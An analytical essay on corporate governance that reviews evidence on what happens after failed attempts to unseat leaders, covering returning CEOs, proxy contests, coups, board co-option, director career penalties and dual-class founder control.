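A search of work up to 2026 found no study of returning chief executives that records whether the first exit was forced or how the second term ended. Cohn and colleagues recorded forced exits but did not follow any leader into a second term. The studies of returning chief executives follow second terms, but their published results do not separate leaders who were forced out from those who chose to leave. Most probably chose to leave, because nearly all of those in Fahlenbrach's data still sat on the board and their average age was 61.

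Share performance is also a poor measure of oversight. A returning leader may do badly because the directors are afraid to intervene, or because the company was already failing and even an attentive board could not save it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare how much poor performance raises the chance that a chief executive leaves, for those who have returned and for others.

Insightia reports that returning chief executives stay for about 1.5 years, compared with an average tenure of seven years across the index. Many of these second terms are short by design. Jones notes that most returners leave within three years, just long enough to put the company right and arrange the succession. Their short tenure therefore does not necessarily show that boards quickly remove returners who fail, which would be the opposite of entrenchment.

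The 1.5-year figure is also hard to interpret because most of the returns were recent. Of the 35 companies, 19 had reappointed their leader in 2022 and another four in early 2023, and up to 22 of the returners were still in post. If 1.5 years is the average time that all 35 had served so far, they had served 52.5 years in total and at least 13 had left. That is at least one departure for roughly every four years served, so a typical second term could last much longer than 1.5 years. If the figure covers only completed terms, it excludes everyone still in post.

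Even a researcher who coded every exit in Bingham and Howell's sample would have little to work with. Suppose 13% of the 167 returners had originally been forced out, the same share as in Parrino's study. That would be about 22 people. If each served three more years and faced the ordinary yearly risk of a forced exit, about 3% in Lyman's data, the expected number of second dismissals would be

22 × 3 × 0.03 ≈ 2

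If returning had halved these chief executives' risk of dismissal, the expected number of dismissals would be one instead of two. No statistical test could reliably detect that difference, and the group of leaders whom boards took back within days or weeks would be even smaller. A useful study would have to add smaller and foreign companies, or measure things that change more often than the chief executive does, such as board membership and pay.

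Some recent evidence suggests that how a chief executive arrives can affect whether the board later dismisses them. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* describes research by Langan, who found that boards were significantly less likely to remove a poorly performing chief executive who had followed an interim one. If directors hold back because they dread another upheaval, they might be just as reluctant to dismiss a leader they reinstated after a crisis. However, Langan's finding concerns successors to interim leaders, and few of those successors would have had the personal following that can bring an ousted founder back.

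## What follows failed takeovers, shareholder revolts and coups

Dismissals that a board quickly reverses are too rare to study statistically, but other attempts to unseat leaders fail often enough to be studied this way. Chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs after surviving a takeover bid or a shareholder revolt, whereas dictators who survive a coup tend to consolidate power. One possible reason is that dictators can remove their challengers and chief executives usually cannot.

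### Failed takeovers and proxy contests

Some bidders try to buy a company against the wishes of its managers, whom they often intend to replace, while others run a proxy contest to win control of the board. In *Active investors and management turnover following unsuccessful control contests*, Denis and Serrano (1996) followed companies that had fought off such a challenge between 1983 and 1989, and found that 34% had changed their top manager within two years. *The Disciplinary Role of Failed Takeover Attempts* lists this among three studies with rates above 30%, almost double the normal rate.

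The normal rate may be the wrong comparison, because companies that attract a challenge are often doing badly already. Fleming (1995), in *New Evidence on the Effectiveness of the Proxy Mechanism*, found that the shares of companies facing a threatened proxy contest had lagged the market by 17.5% over roughly the previous five years. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, 18.73% of chief executives left each year at companies in the bottom tenth by stock returns. Two years at that rate give

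1 − (1 − 0.1873)² ≈ 34%

which is the same as Denis and Serrano's figure. The match is partly luck, since few companies stay in the bottom tenth for two years running and the two studies cover different years. Still, a company in deep trouble seems to change leaders about this often without any takeover bid, so the bid itself may add much less than the doubling suggests. On the other hand, nothing in these figures suggests that surviving a bid protects a chief executive.

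In Denis and Serrano's sample, the departures occurred mainly at poorly performing companies in which an outside investor had bought a large stake. Liu, in *Revisiting the disciplinary role of failed takeover attempts*, found that chief executives were less likely to leave if their company had restructured during the bid. At companies that had not restructured, an active outside investor was more likely to appear and help force the chief executive out. A leader can therefore become safer after a failed challenge without being entrenched, by fixing what the challengers complained about.

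Walsh and Kosnik (1993) found little support for the idea that raiders discipline managers. In *Corporate Raiders and Their Disciplinary Role in the Market for Corporate Control*, they compared the turnover of officers and directors at companies that raiders had targeted with turnover at those companies' nearest competitors and in a control group.

Leaders leave more often after proxy contests, but the overall figures combine contests that dissidents lost with those they won. *Proxy Contests* (Maloney, 2000) summarises Mulherin and Poulsen's study of 270 contests for board seats between 1979 and 1994. Dissidents won seats about half the time, and the most senior officer, normally the chief executive, lost the post in 61% of cases. Takeovers do not explain this rate, because 122 of the 197 companies that were not acquired (62%) also replaced their senior management.

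Dissident victories explain more of the turnover, but not all of it. Even if the senior officer left after every contest in which dissidents won a seat, that would account for only about 135 of the roughly 165 departures. The other 30 must have followed contests in which dissidents won no seats, so the senior officer left after at least a fifth of the dissidents' defeats. That bound is approximate because it relies on the figure "about half". Maloney identifies 25 unsuccessful contests after which the managers left, and assumes that the contest prompted the board to act. Shareholders in those companies gained about as much as shareholders did from successful contests that ended in a takeover.

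A chief executive may also lose the job later if someone buys the company. According to Fleming, DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1989), in *Proxy contests and the governance of publicly held corporations*, attributed nearly all the rise in share value around proxy contests to companies that were acquired as a result of the dissidents' campaign. *Corporate Behavior After the Proxy Contest for Control* reports that companies whose dissidents had lost were more likely to make losses and to change owners in the medium term. Counting only dismissals therefore understates how many chief executives leave after defeating a challenge.

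### Campaigns to withhold votes

Shareholders who cannot afford a proxy contest can ask others to withhold their votes from the company's own candidates. Under the usual rules of the 1990s, an unopposed director kept the seat even if most shareholders withheld their votes. Every such campaign failed in the sense that it could embarrass directors but not remove them.

Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke (2008), in *Do boards pay attention when institutional investor activists “just vote no”?*, studied 112 of these campaigns from 1990 to 2003. Typically, a public pension fund sponsored a campaign against a large company that was doing badly. According to Woidtke's summary of the study (2008), 25% of the targets forced out their chief executive in the year after a campaign, compared with 7.5% of companies with similar sales and performance and 2% of companies in general. If the comparison group was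 about as large as the target group, the 17.5-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures are more convincing than the ones for takeovers, because the comparison companies were performing about as badly as the targets. Pension funds may still have picked companies whose directors were already losing patience, and matching on sales and performance cannot rule that out. But the result held when the researchers allowed for other events happening at the same time, such as board changes or pressure from large shareholders.

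Campaigns about the company's performance or strategy had more effect than those about narrow governance complaints. After these campaigns, 31% of the targets forced out their chief executive, and half of the rest made other strategic changes. Together that is about two-thirds of the targets:

0.31 + (0.69 × 0.5) ≈ 66%

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, a campaign like this would increase q, the loss that directors suffer if they keep a poor chief executive. Grundfest similarly predicted in 1993 that directors would act quickly to avoid further embarrassment. The results are some of the best support for the hopeful view that a public complaint can strengthen oversight even when it removes nobody.

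The effect of shareholder dissent also depends on who dissents. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2025) shows that a director's chance of staying on the board is more than twice as sensitive to dissent from active funds, which choose their shares, as to dissent from passive funds, which mostly track an index. The evidence is consistent with directors fearing that active funds will sell, but not with active funds being better informed. Hedge funds seldom seek control of a company, yet *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* found that they got at least part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases, and that chief executives left more often afterwards. *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* suggests that independent directors are also at risk, even without a proxy contest.

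### Why the pressure outlasts the defeat

Outside challengers who lose usually still own their shares. In the contests Fleming studied that went to a vote, the median dissident held 8.7% of the company at the start and 9.9% at the time of the result. The board of the auction house Sotheby's rejected a demand from the hedge fund Third Point that the chief executive resign. Third Point kept its stake, started a proxy contest, and received three board seats in a settlement in 2014. The chief executive announced his resignation later that year.

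Companies sometimes pay a challenger to leave. Of the 185 threatened contests in Fleming's sample, 51 ended in a settlement before any vote. In 27 of these the dissident got board seats, and in 17 the company bought the dissident's shares, which rid the chief executive of the challenger at the shareholders' expense.

The original complaint often persists. In Mulherin and Poulsen's data, companies that kept their senior management and were not acquired did about 20% worse than the market in the year after the proxy contest. That gave directors who had defended the chief executive against outsiders a new reason to reconsider their support.

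After a failed takeover bid, directors could also dismiss the chief executive without admitting defeat. They have usually been on the same side as the chief executive during the bid, so a dismissal a year later looks like the board's own decision. No director has yet voted against the chief executive and lost, so C, the personal harm that directors expect from a failed attempt at dismissal, need not have risen. Directors who have just reinstated someone cannot dismiss that person without appearing to admit defeat.

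Dismissals can become more common without boards becoming more vigilant. Denis and Denis (1995), in *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals*, found that forced resignations were rare and resulted more from outside forces, such as large shareholders and takeover attempts, than from normal monitoring by the board. If a chief executive is dismissed after a failed bid, the board may have been weak throughout and acted only under outside pressure.

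### Failed coups and purges

A coup is an attempt by insiders, usually soldiers, to seize power from a ruler. About half of all attempts fail, often partly by chance. Bokobza, Krishnarajan, Nyrup and colleagues (2022), in *The Morning After*, give bad weather and poor network connections as examples. Failed coups help with the selection problem because, if luck helps decide which rulers survive, the survivors are not simply the strong ones. A later change in their power is then more likely to result from the failed coup.

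Bokobza and colleagues studied the careers of over 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships from 1966 to 2016. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an additional 8 to 11% of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt, or two or three more ministers in a cabinet of 25. Ministers who held senior posts or the defence and foreign portfolios were most at risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Veteran loyalists in minor posts were no more likely than usual to be replaced.

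Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) reproduced these results in *Replication of The Morning After*, and the results held in nearly all of their further tests. The effect on the cabinet as a whole was no longer statistically significant in a version that kept all the original controls and added measures of how the ruler had already divided the armed forces to prevent coups.

A ruler who replaces ministers has not necessarily become more powerful, so political scientists have scored how much power dictators hold personally, from 0 to 1. The score is higher if, for example, the dictator controls the security forces, promotes officers for their loyalty or fills high offices alone. In data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, it rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06, nearly seven times as much, when the dictator survives one. Most of the rise comes within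 two years, and the long-run effect is smaller and less certain.

A stricter test compares 23 rulers who survived a coup with rulers who had faced only successful coups, weighted so that both groups' scores moved together beforehand. After a year, the survivors' scores were about 0.06 higher. But the test leaves out rulers who fell to another coup within three years. Some of them may not have gained power after the first attempt, so the estimate could be too high.

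Muammar Gaddafi at first chaired Libya's Revolutionary Command Council, a body of twelve officers who were meant to share power. After some of them took part in a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and in 1977 he abolished it. Cause and effect are harder to separate in Algeria, because Houari Boumédiène had already stopped convening the ruling council and had dismissed or reassigned five of its members before his army chief attempted a coup in December 1967. The attempt was partly a response to Boumédiène's growing power, and its failure increased that power further.

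The same data show no comparable rise in personal power after assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil war, so danger alone does not seem to be enough to cause one. A failed coup also reveals which insiders are disloyal and leaves the others less able to act together. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, found evidence for this loss of coordination in records of military purges under 438 dictators, and argues that it is temporary. Rulers may need to act during such a period because moving against powerful insiders is risky. Sudduth, in *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, proposes that, contrary to the usual view, leaders become less likely to start weakening the army as the risk of a coup rises.

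Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after a failed coup stayed in power longer, while democratic leaders gained nothing from purging. Selection bias is a greater concern here than in the research on coups and cabinets. Luck may determine whether a coup fails, but not how harshly a leader can respond, and leaders who could carry out a severe purge were probably stronger already.

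### Party leaders who won and left

Leaders in democracies can survive a revolt and still lose the job within months. In December 2018 Conservative members of the British parliament held a confidence vote on their leader, Prime Minister Theresa May, and she won by 200 to 117. Party rules then protected her from another vote for a year. But her opponents kept their seats, and many of them objected to her agreement on leaving the European Union, which parliament rejected three times over the next few months. In May 2019 she announced that she would resign.

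Boris Johnson won a confidence vote by 211 to 148 in June 2022 but announced his resignation a month later, after dozens of ministers quit. In 2019 he had punished open rebels by expelling 21 members from the parliamentary party for voting against him, but the confidence vote was secret, so he could not be sure who the 148 were.

Other leaders fared better. John Major forced a leadership election in 1995, won it by 218 votes to 89 and led the Conservatives until they lost the general election almost two years later. In 2016 Labour MPs passed a motion of no confidence in their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, by 172 votes to 40. He refused to resign, the party membership re-elected him, and he stayed until 2020. Leaders can therefore survive such votes with their opponents still in place, although a few famous cases cannot establish how often leaders fall after them.

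### Could the leader remove the challengers?

The table sorts the cases by whether the leader could remove the challengers after the attempt failed.

| Failed challenge | Could the leader remove the challengers? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid or proxy contest | Seldom, unless the company bought their shares | 34% of companies changed their top manager within two years (Denis and Serrano) |
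| Campaign to withhold votes | No | 25% forced out the chief executive within a year, against 7.5% of similar companies (Del Guercio and colleagues) |
| Coup in a dictatorship | Often | More ministers lost their posts (Bokobza and colleagues), and rulers who purged more severely lasted longer (Easton and Siverson) |
| Confidence votes on May and Johnson | No, as the ballot was secret | Both announced their departure within six months |

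The pattern fits, but dictatorships and listed companies differ in so many ways that it proves little. The studies also measure different outcomes, since most of those on companies count departures, while much of the research on coups measures power. A leader can gain power and still be in danger. Gaddafi, for example, faced further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993.

Comparisons within one setting are more informative. Among companies, departures after a failed challenge occurred mainly where an outside investor with a large stake could press for them. Dictators who carried out severe purges tended to rule longer. Both results are consistent with the idea that removing challengers protects leaders. But investors may buy into companies where they already expect a change, and strong dictators may find it easier to purge, which could also explain the results.

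Corbyn could not remove the 172 members of parliament who opposed him, but they could not remove him either, because Labour's members chose the leader. The outcome depended on who had the final say and whether the challengers could win them over. Threatening to leave can give people as much power as being able to stay. Active funds influence boards because they might sell their shares, and Johnson's ministers brought him down by resigning.

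Poor results are the main rival explanation for the company findings. If a company keeps losing money, its directors may dismiss the chief executive whether or not any challenger remains. Del Guercio and colleagues' matched comparison suggests that poor results do not fully explain the findings. But pension funds almost always remain after a campaign, so the comparison cannot show what happens when the challengers leave.

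Researchers could run a more direct test with Fleming's settlements by comparing how many chief executives had left two years later at the 17 companies that bought out their challenger and the 27 that gave the challenger board seats. But the sample is too small. If the rates were 17% and 34%, about three would have left in the first group and nine in the second, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A larger sample might answer the question, if researchers could account for the possibility that stronger chief executives may find it easier to get a buyout approved.

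### Where a company board fits

In one respect, directors who try to dismiss a chief executive are more like coup plotters than like shareholders or members of parliament. They are few and work with the leader, who soon learns who they were. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, ρ is the probability that the chief executive finds out what each director said. It is close to one for these directors, while the equivalent probability for members of parliament who vote in secret is close to zero.

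Unlike a dictator, a chief executive without a majority of the votes cannot dismiss opponents on the board and has to bargain with them. A leader whom staff and investors want back can make the directors' departure a condition of returning. The leader's bargaining power depends on the crisis and may fade when it ends, much as Koga argues that the weakness of a dictator's rivals is temporary. Directors who leave also don't face prison or exile, and they can still speak to regulators, investors and the press.

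Outside pressure after a failed takeover will probably be weaker at companies with a controlling shareholder, although Kastiel, in *Against All Odds*, found a surprising number of hedge fund campaigns at such companies. OpenAI's investors have no ordinary board election in which to withhold their votes, but they can refuse to invest more. They wanted Altman back in 2023, so their presence protects him for as long as they continue to support him.

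If boards behave like the councils around dictators, directors who opposed the leader should leave within a year or two of the reinstatement, and the leader should gain more say over who replaces them. If those directors stay, or if large shareholders who share their doubts about the leader choose the replacements, the record of failed takeovers and withheld votes is the better guide, and the leader is more likely to be dismissed later.

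## What happens to directors who move against a chief executive

Directors who dismiss a chief executive are more likely than their peers to lose a board seat, even when the dismissal holds. Nearly all the evidence comes from such dismissals, which leave the ousted leader with little power to retaliate. When a removal fails, the leader stays or returns, and is better placed to retaliate against the directors.

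### After a successful dismissal

In 2025 the governance news site Board Agenda reported that sacking a chief executive can harm a director's career, drawing on research by von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), of the universities of Zurich and St Gallen. Their paper, *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, covers 1,773 departures of chief executives from S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2017. They classified 283 of these, or 16%, as forced. They excluded departures that followed a proxy contest or government intervention, so in the remaining cases the board itself had made the decision.

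Shareholders of a company that has just fired its chief executive may be angry with the directors about its poor results rather than the firing. The researchers therefore measured the share of votes that shareholders withheld from its outside directors (those who are not also executives) at another company where they also sat on the board. At the next re-election, this share rose by 1.2 percentage points more than it did for other directors in the same industry and year, which is about a fifth of the 6.1% average. The increase is more than twice that after a company corrects its published accounts, and half that after a bankruptcy.

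The researchers also matched companies that had forced out a chief executive with companies that had not but were equally likely to, given their results, governance and other characteristics. The gap was still about one point, and it remained when they also matched the companies on how negative their news coverage had been. Matching cannot account for what shareholders learn from the dismissal itself. If directors act on a problem that only they know about, shareholders may blame them for not noticing it sooner.

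It is less clear how much losing another percentage point of the vote harms a director. Fos (2013), in *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, cites evidence that low votes do not seem to damage directors' reputations. But von Meyerinck and colleagues cite newer research linking even modest increases in withheld votes to committee demotions and fewer opportunities elsewhere.

The table compares the careers of directors who had forced out a chief executive with those of colleagues on their other boards who had not. It gives the difference between the two groups in the chance of each outcome.

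| Outcome for the director | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lost at least one board seat | +7.6 points | +9.7 points |
| Gained at least one board seat | No significant difference | +8.7 points |
| Held no board seats at all | +12.1 points | +9.2 points |

Across the whole sample, 13.1% of directors lost a seat within one year and 46.0% within five. Almost all the extra losses were at the company that had fired its chief executive. Over five years, directors gained enough new seats to offset these losses, but the new seats were at smaller companies.

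The one-year figures for directors with no seats left are hard to reconcile with those for lost seats. Anyone with no seats left has lost at least one, so complete exits can rise by more than seat losses only if unusually few of these directors lost some seats and kept others. Directors also choose to leave boards, for instance because they disagreed with the dismissal. Such choices do not affect the voting results, but the researchers caution that the career results may reflect them.

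Withheld votes rose significantly only after dismissals that followed poor results, and they rose twice as much when the company had not announced a permanent successor at the same time. Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that shareholders punish boards for acting late or unprepared. If so, directors who dismiss a leader for a lack of candour while the company is thriving have less to fear, provided they have a successor ready. But about 88% of the forced departures in the main sample followed poor results, and the remaining 25 or so are too few to rule out a penalty.

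Whether a director keeps the seat also depends on which side he or she took. Farrell and Whidbee (2000) found that outside directors were more likely to leave after a forced succession, especially those who had close ties to the ousted leader, owned few shares or chose a poor replacement. Directors who stayed were more likely to gain seats on other boards than directors who stayed at similar companies. Some of the directors who leave after a successful dismissal are therefore allies of the ousted leader. If the losing side also leaves after a failed removal, the directors who attempted it would go and the leader's supporters would stay.

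*How Does Forced-CEO-Turnover Experience Affect Directors?* (2020) reports that directors who have been through a chief executive's forced departure are more willing to fire the chief executives of underperforming companies, and that shareholders of such companies react well when these directors join the board. They gain slightly fewer additional board seats, but the loss is greater for directors who keep the chief executive of a failing company. This seems to conflict with the Swiss voting results, in which directors who acted did worse than directors of similar companies who did not. Both could be true, since shareholders may resent a late dismissal while other boards value someone who has managed one.

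### The cost of defending a leader

Directors who protect a chief executive from dissatisfied shareholders can also lose board seats and income. Fos and Tsoutsoura studied all US proxy contests between 1996 and 2010 in *Shareholder democracy in play* (2014). Four years after a contest, more than 80% of the incumbent directors had left the targeted company's board. Over five years, the number of seats they held on other boards fell by more than 30%. Fos estimates that the median director lost over $1.9 million in income in the 12 years before retirement.

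Dissidents tend to target struggling companies, whose directors might have lost seats anyway. The researchers therefore compared directors on the same classified boards. Those who faced election during the contest lost an average of 0.65 seats at other companies, while colleagues whose terms had longer to run lost 0.44. The election schedule was set before the contest, so the gap of 0.21 seats probably results from facing the vote. Directors facing election lost about 48% more seats than their colleagues, although the figure in Fos's summary is almost 60%.

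Incumbents who faced the vote and kept their seats lost an average of 0.36 seats on other boards, while those whom shareholders voted out lost 0.81. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation because shareholders may vote out the directors who already have the worst reputations.

A director who doubts a leader therefore has reason to fear both acting and not acting. But investors can punish inaction this way only if they have a realistic chance of winning a board election.

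### Objecting without a dismissal

Directors can be penalized even if they keep their seats. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) examined how members of the corporate elite may impose informal social sanctions, which they call social distancing, on directors who help a board gain more control over management. Colleagues might, for instance, stop asking for a director's opinion or exclude the director from private conversations. Studies that count board seats would miss these sanctions. Being shut out in this way could also make directors less effective, since they need their colleagues' votes and much of the persuading happens outside formal meetings.

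US companies rarely publish how individual directors voted, but China has required listed companies to do so since 2004. For *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected the votes on 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012. Management or controlling shareholders had sponsored almost all of these proposals. The researchers compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain who dissented.

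Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term dissented less than second-term colleagues on the same board, plausibly because they still needed management's support for reappointment. This fits economic models in which directors stay silent to protect their seats. But second-term directors also know the company better and may spot more problems. Younger directors and those with stronger reputations also dissented more, which suggests that some directors expect dissent to help their careers.

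Dissenting seems to have helped the directors who did it. They later gained more board seats at other companies and were less likely to face regulatory sanctions when a company had done wrong. Their votes rarely stopped a proposal, but press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level that week, and its shares fell by an average of 2.6%. Banks also reduced credit and regulators took more enforcement action, so a director who loses a vote can still alert people who have power over the company.

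Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, reached a different conclusion about careers. They studied Chinese independent directors who had publicly opposed major board decisions. Investors seemed to value such oversight, but directors were not rewarded for it in the market for board seats. Du and colleagues suggest this may be because controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat and may prefer lax directors. The disagreement may also stem partly from the data. Du and colleagues used directors' published opinions, but Jiang and colleagues point out that independent directors on a Chinese board issue a joint report, which does not show which of them objected.

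Jiang and colleagues warn against generalising from China, where the state or another large shareholder controls many listed companies. Disclosure also differs. Other companies can reward a dissenter only if they know about the dissent. In the United States, a chief executive may find out who objected in the boardroom while outsiders do not, so a director risks the penalty with little hope of the reward. After a failed removal, however, the names of the directors who acted usually become public.

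### How co-option affects dismissals

When directors leave after a failed removal, later oversight depends on their replacements. Coles and colleagues measure a chief executive's likely influence over a board as

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

Co-option ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a board has ten members, all of whom joined before the current leader took office. If two leave after a reinstatement and the company replaces them, co-option rises from 0 to 0.2. With seven replacements, it rises to 0.7.

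Coles and colleagues' main estimate gives a rough idea of what that difference could mean. It relates the odds of a forced exit (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying) to the company's share return over the past year. If the shares trail the market by 50 percentage points, the odds are higher than if they had matched the market, by a factor of

e^(0.5 × (2.153 − 2.021 × co-option))

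The bad year multiplies the odds by about 2.4 when co-option is 0.2, by about 1.4 when it is 0.7, and by less than 1.1 when the board is fully co-opted. If the estimate applied to reinstated leaders and reflected cause and effect, a leader with seven new directors out of ten would be much less exposed to bad results than one with two.

In the same regression, higher co-option goes with more forced exits at any realistic share return, even though the link between results and dismissals is weaker. This may be partly mechanical, because co-option builds up during a leader's term and so tends to be high when the leader leaves, and the regression uses only companies that had at least one forced exit. The regression controls for tenure, but perhaps not fully. By contrast, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which co-opted directors made dismissal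 less likely.

Long-serving chief executives may also be secure for reasons unrelated to their boards. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict. The findings were mostly similar, but in one version that let other governance features affect the link between company performance and dismissals, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.195).

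Their best evidence on causation comes from the 2002 stock-exchange rules on independent directors, which raised co-option at some companies. The estimated effect on the link between results and dismissals was 8.92, compared with about 2 in the ordinary analysis, but with a z-statistic of only 1.7. The standard error is therefore about

8.92 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.2

which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 19. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but says little about its size. The evidence that co-option raises pay is stronger. In the ordinary analysis, pay was about 7% higher when co-option was one standard deviation (0.32) higher, and the effect remained clearly significant in the test based on the 2002 rules.

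A company could also benefit when its managers are less exposed to the consequences of bad results. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, arguing that managers take more worthwhile risks when a failed project is less likely to cost them their jobs. Miah and Hasan instead associate co-opted boards with higher pay and poor financial performance. Even if the favourable view is right, it applies to business failures and gives a board no reason to tolerate a chief executive who misleads it.

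Coles and colleagues also found that dismissals of chief executives were more closely tied to poor results when boards had more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. If such directors lead a failed removal and then leave, the board loses the members most associated with active oversight, whoever replaces them.

### Who chose the new directors

In ordinary years, a director's appointment date is a reasonable guide to the chief executive's influence. The chief executive usually at least approves the candidates, and shareholders almost always elect them. After a failed removal, other people may have more say in choosing directors. The table shows three possible outcomes for the invented ten-member board.

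| What happens after the reinstatement | Co-option | Directors the leader chose |
|---|---|---|
| Two directors leave, and the leader chooses their successors | 0.2 | 2 |
| Seven leave, and the leader chooses their successors | 0.7 | 7 |
| Seven leave, and investors and the departing directors choose the successors | 0.7 | 0 |

The measure cannot distinguish between the last two boards, although their oversight might differ greatly. It can also make a loyal board look independent. If only two of ten directors leave, co-option is 0.2 even if the other eight all campaigned for the leader's return.

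Co-option also barely changes if a founder has run the company from the start, because almost every director joined later and the measure is close to 1 before and after the crisis. Restarting the count at the reinstatement would be worse, because every director already on the board would then count as independent of the leader. Co-option would fall to zero that day, even though the leader had just won.

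The 2002 rules do not solve these problems, because chief executives could still influence the choice of new directors. The experiment therefore cannot show how directors chosen by a leader's opponents would behave. For a reinstated leader, it would be more informative to record who proposed each new director, whether the leader could veto the choice and who decides on renomination. Renomination matters because a director chosen by the leader's opponents may later need the leader's support to stay on the board, as first-term directors in China seem to.

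### When the dismissal fails

None of these career studies separately tracks directors who dismissed a chief executive and then had to take that person back. Von Meyerinck and colleagues counted a departure as forced only if the chief executive left the company within a month and did not keep a board seat. The size of the penalty for a failed dismissal can therefore only be inferred.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive are probably at greater risk of losing their seats at the company if the chief executive is reinstated than if the dismissal holds. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board. Even in the Swiss data, where the leader had gone, directors lost seats mainly at that leader's company.

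Moving against a chief executive could help or hurt directors' reputations at other companies. Shareholders were harsher when a board had no permanent successor ready, and a board that quickly reverses itself will often look unprepared. But if later events support the directors' complaint, other companies may respect them more, as seems to have happened to the Chinese dissenters in Jiang and colleagues' study. The career evidence comes largely from people with seats at several companies, and a director with no other board seats has less to lose in this respect.

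Later oversight depends more on what the remaining and new directors expect would happen to them than on what the departed directors suffered. If the episode doubled the personal harm they expect from another failed attempt, from 3 to 6 in the earlier example of a director's decision, they would need a 75% chance of success before acting, up from 60%.

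## How founders keep control, and when they lose it anyway

A director who wants a 75% chance of success before acting has to judge how powerful the leader is. Some of that power is formal and comes from shares with extra votes, agreements that bind other shareholders' votes, and rights to name directors. The rest is informal and comes from a belief among staff, investors, customers or governments that the company would do worse under anyone else. A listed company's filings show formal power, but informal power is hard to measure until a board challenges the leader.

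### How ten-vote shares add up

Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than others. The typical ratio is ten to one, according to the law professors Aran and Pollman, in *Ousted* (2024). If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, then

founder's share of the votes = 10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder owns a fraction f of a company's shares, with 10 votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority when 10f exceeds 1 − f. This requires f to be above 1/11, or about 9.1%. At the exercise company Peloton and the image-sharing site Pinterest, the special shares carried 20 votes each, which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

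| Founder's stake in the company | Votes with ten-vote shares | Votes with 20-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 20% | 71% | 83% |

A founder who owns 10% of a company can win any ordinary vote if the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, but bears only ten cents of each dollar the company loses.

Founders can also gain control without buying more shares, because the special shares usually become one-vote shares when their holders sell them. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and early investors own 40%, all in ten-vote shares, while the public owns the rest in one-vote shares. The founder has 18% of the votes. If the early investors sell everything to the public, the founder's share of the votes rises to 53%. Something similar happened at Pinterest. Just after it went public in 2019, co-founders Ben Silbermann and Evan Sharp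 together held 13.4% of the votes. Other holders then sold faster than Silbermann did, and his share of the votes alone grew to 37%.

Boards typically keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even in dual-class companies, as Deccan Chronicle noted in a 2026 report on SpaceX. Under SpaceX's proposed terms, only holders of its ten-vote Class B shares, not the board, could dismiss Musk, who owned 93.6% of those shares before the offering, according to investingLive (2026). Class B holders would also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed, according to a 2026 letter to the company from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. Musk could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares.

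Founders can get similar power by contract. At the software company Palantir, a trust holds special shares that guarantee the co-founders at least 49.99% of the votes. Such arrangements have become more common. In 2004, 3% of companies going public had dual-class shares of any kind, while from 2017 to 2019, 19% had founder-controlled dual-class shares.

### Founders who left despite their votes

Aran and Pollman argue that legal scholars overrate these protections. A founder can't use votes to raise money, stop an investigation or keep staff from leaving, and under enough pressure may prefer to resign.

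Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017. Employees had complained of a hostile workplace, and Uber had used a program called Greyball to evade law enforcement. The investors who pushed him out had only 40% of the votes. Kalanick kept his board seat, along with the right he had obtained in 2016 to fill three new ones. Benchmark, an Uber investor, sued to remove him from the board. They settled as part of a deal in which Kalanick sold almost a third of his 10% stake to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal also expanded the board from 11 directors to 17, which reduced his influence. He left the board in December 2019, two and a half years after resigning as chief executive, having sold his remaining shares.

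Adam Neumann lost his position at the office-sharing company WeWork even though he held a majority of the votes. In 2019 WeWork shelved its plan to go public after investors balked at its valuation and governance, which left it short of cash. Neumann was also in financial difficulty because banks had lent him hundreds of millions of dollars against his WeWork shares. SoftBank agreed to rescue the company, buy most of his shares and lend him $500 million to repay the banks, and he stepped down. His votes helped him get these exceptionally generous terms.

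At Peloton, John Foley and two co-founders held nearly 58% of the votes. Blackwells Capital, an activist hedge fund, could not outvote them, so it tried to persuade Foley to leave. He had pledged about a fifth of his stake as security for personal loans, and the shares had fallen to a tenth of their earlier value. He resigned as chief executive in February 2022 and as chair that September, though he denies that his lenders' demands were the main reason.

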